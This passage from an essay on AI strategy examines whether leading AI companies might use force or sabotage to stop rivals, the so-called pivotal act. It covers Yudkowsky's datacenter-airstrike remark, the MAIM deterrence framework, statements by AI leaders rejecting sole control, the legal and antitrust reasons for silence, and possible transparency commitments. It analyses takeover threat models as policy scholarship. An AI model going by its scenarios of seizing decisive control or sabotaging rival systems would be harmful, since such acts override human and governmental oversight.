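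Yudkowsky has also argued for leaving the use of force to states. In TIME in 2023, he called for an international agreement to stop frontier AI development and said its members should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", according to MIRI's essay. Unlike a pivotal act, such an agreement would not require anyone to build superintelligence first, but it would still coerce countries that had not signed it.

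*Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes MAIM from a pivotal act. In a pivotal act, one developer stops all the others and keeps its own system, whereas under MAIM several states can stop whoever gets too far ahead. A laboratory known to be planning a pivotal act would be an obvious target for sabotage.

### What people with influence over AI companies have said

Critch wrote in 2022 that, thankfully, no successful AI laboratory was oriented toward pivotal acts, at least not on its own. People who now have influence over leading companies have rejected the idea or something close to it. Paul Christiano, now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, called the notion misguided in a 2022 response to Yudkowsky. He argued that aligned AI could reduce the danger gradually, by helping with safety research and making the risks clear, and that no single act had to be decisive. Karnofsky wrote that he disliked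 framing the problem in terms of pivotal acts, though his extreme case would allow some of the same measures with government backing.

Wang endorsed MAIM before he joined Meta, so he has publicly taken the view that rivals would sabotage a bid for sole control. Amodei told Patel that taking complete control would be wrong. He was talking about countries, but the objection applies at least as strongly to a company.

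These statements are not promises, and a chief executive who had aligned superintelligence and believed a careless rival was six months behind would have much stronger reasons to act than anyone has had so far. The plans from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind leave the use of force to governments and do not cover what each company would do if no government acted in time.

### Why a company might keep quiet about force

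The simplest explanation is that the company does not intend to use force. Most executives presumably expect to deal with rivals by selling better products and asking governments for rules, so they may never think to deny that they plan to attack anyone.

A company that had considered sabotage or force would still have legal reasons not to write it down. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to damage other people's computers without permission. It exempts authorized work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but has no equivalent exemption for a company that believes it is preventing a catastrophe. Employees who agreed to such an attack and started preparing it could face conspiracy charges even if it never happened. Another law, dating from 1794, forbids anyone in the United States to prepare a military expedition against a country with which the United States is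 at peace.

Antitrust law discourages even vague talk of stopping competitors. A plaintiff who accuses a company of attempted monopolization must prove that the company specifically intended to monopolize a market, engaged in anticompetitive conduct, and had a dangerous probability of succeeding. A strategy paper about using a lead to shut down every other developer would be strong evidence of that intent.

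Announcing such a plan could also provoke governments. If Hendrycks and his co-authors are right, China would treat a declared bid for control as a reason to sabotage the company. The U.S. government might react just as strongly, since no government wants a private firm claiming the right to start a conflict with a nuclear power. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models over a much smaller concern.

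A company's silence is very weak evidence that it would use force. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of leading companies would be willing to use force, and that 99% of the willing companies and 90% of the unwilling ones say nothing about it. A company's silence then raises the probability that it is willing from 10% to only about 11%.

A company could make its plans clearer by promising never to interfere with a rival's systems and by letting outsiders check how it uses its most capable models internally. Even these steps would not cover what its customers do. Anthropic's military and intelligence customers have legal authority, which a company lacks, to act against foreign projects, and Anthropic says it cannot control its models once they run in classified systems.
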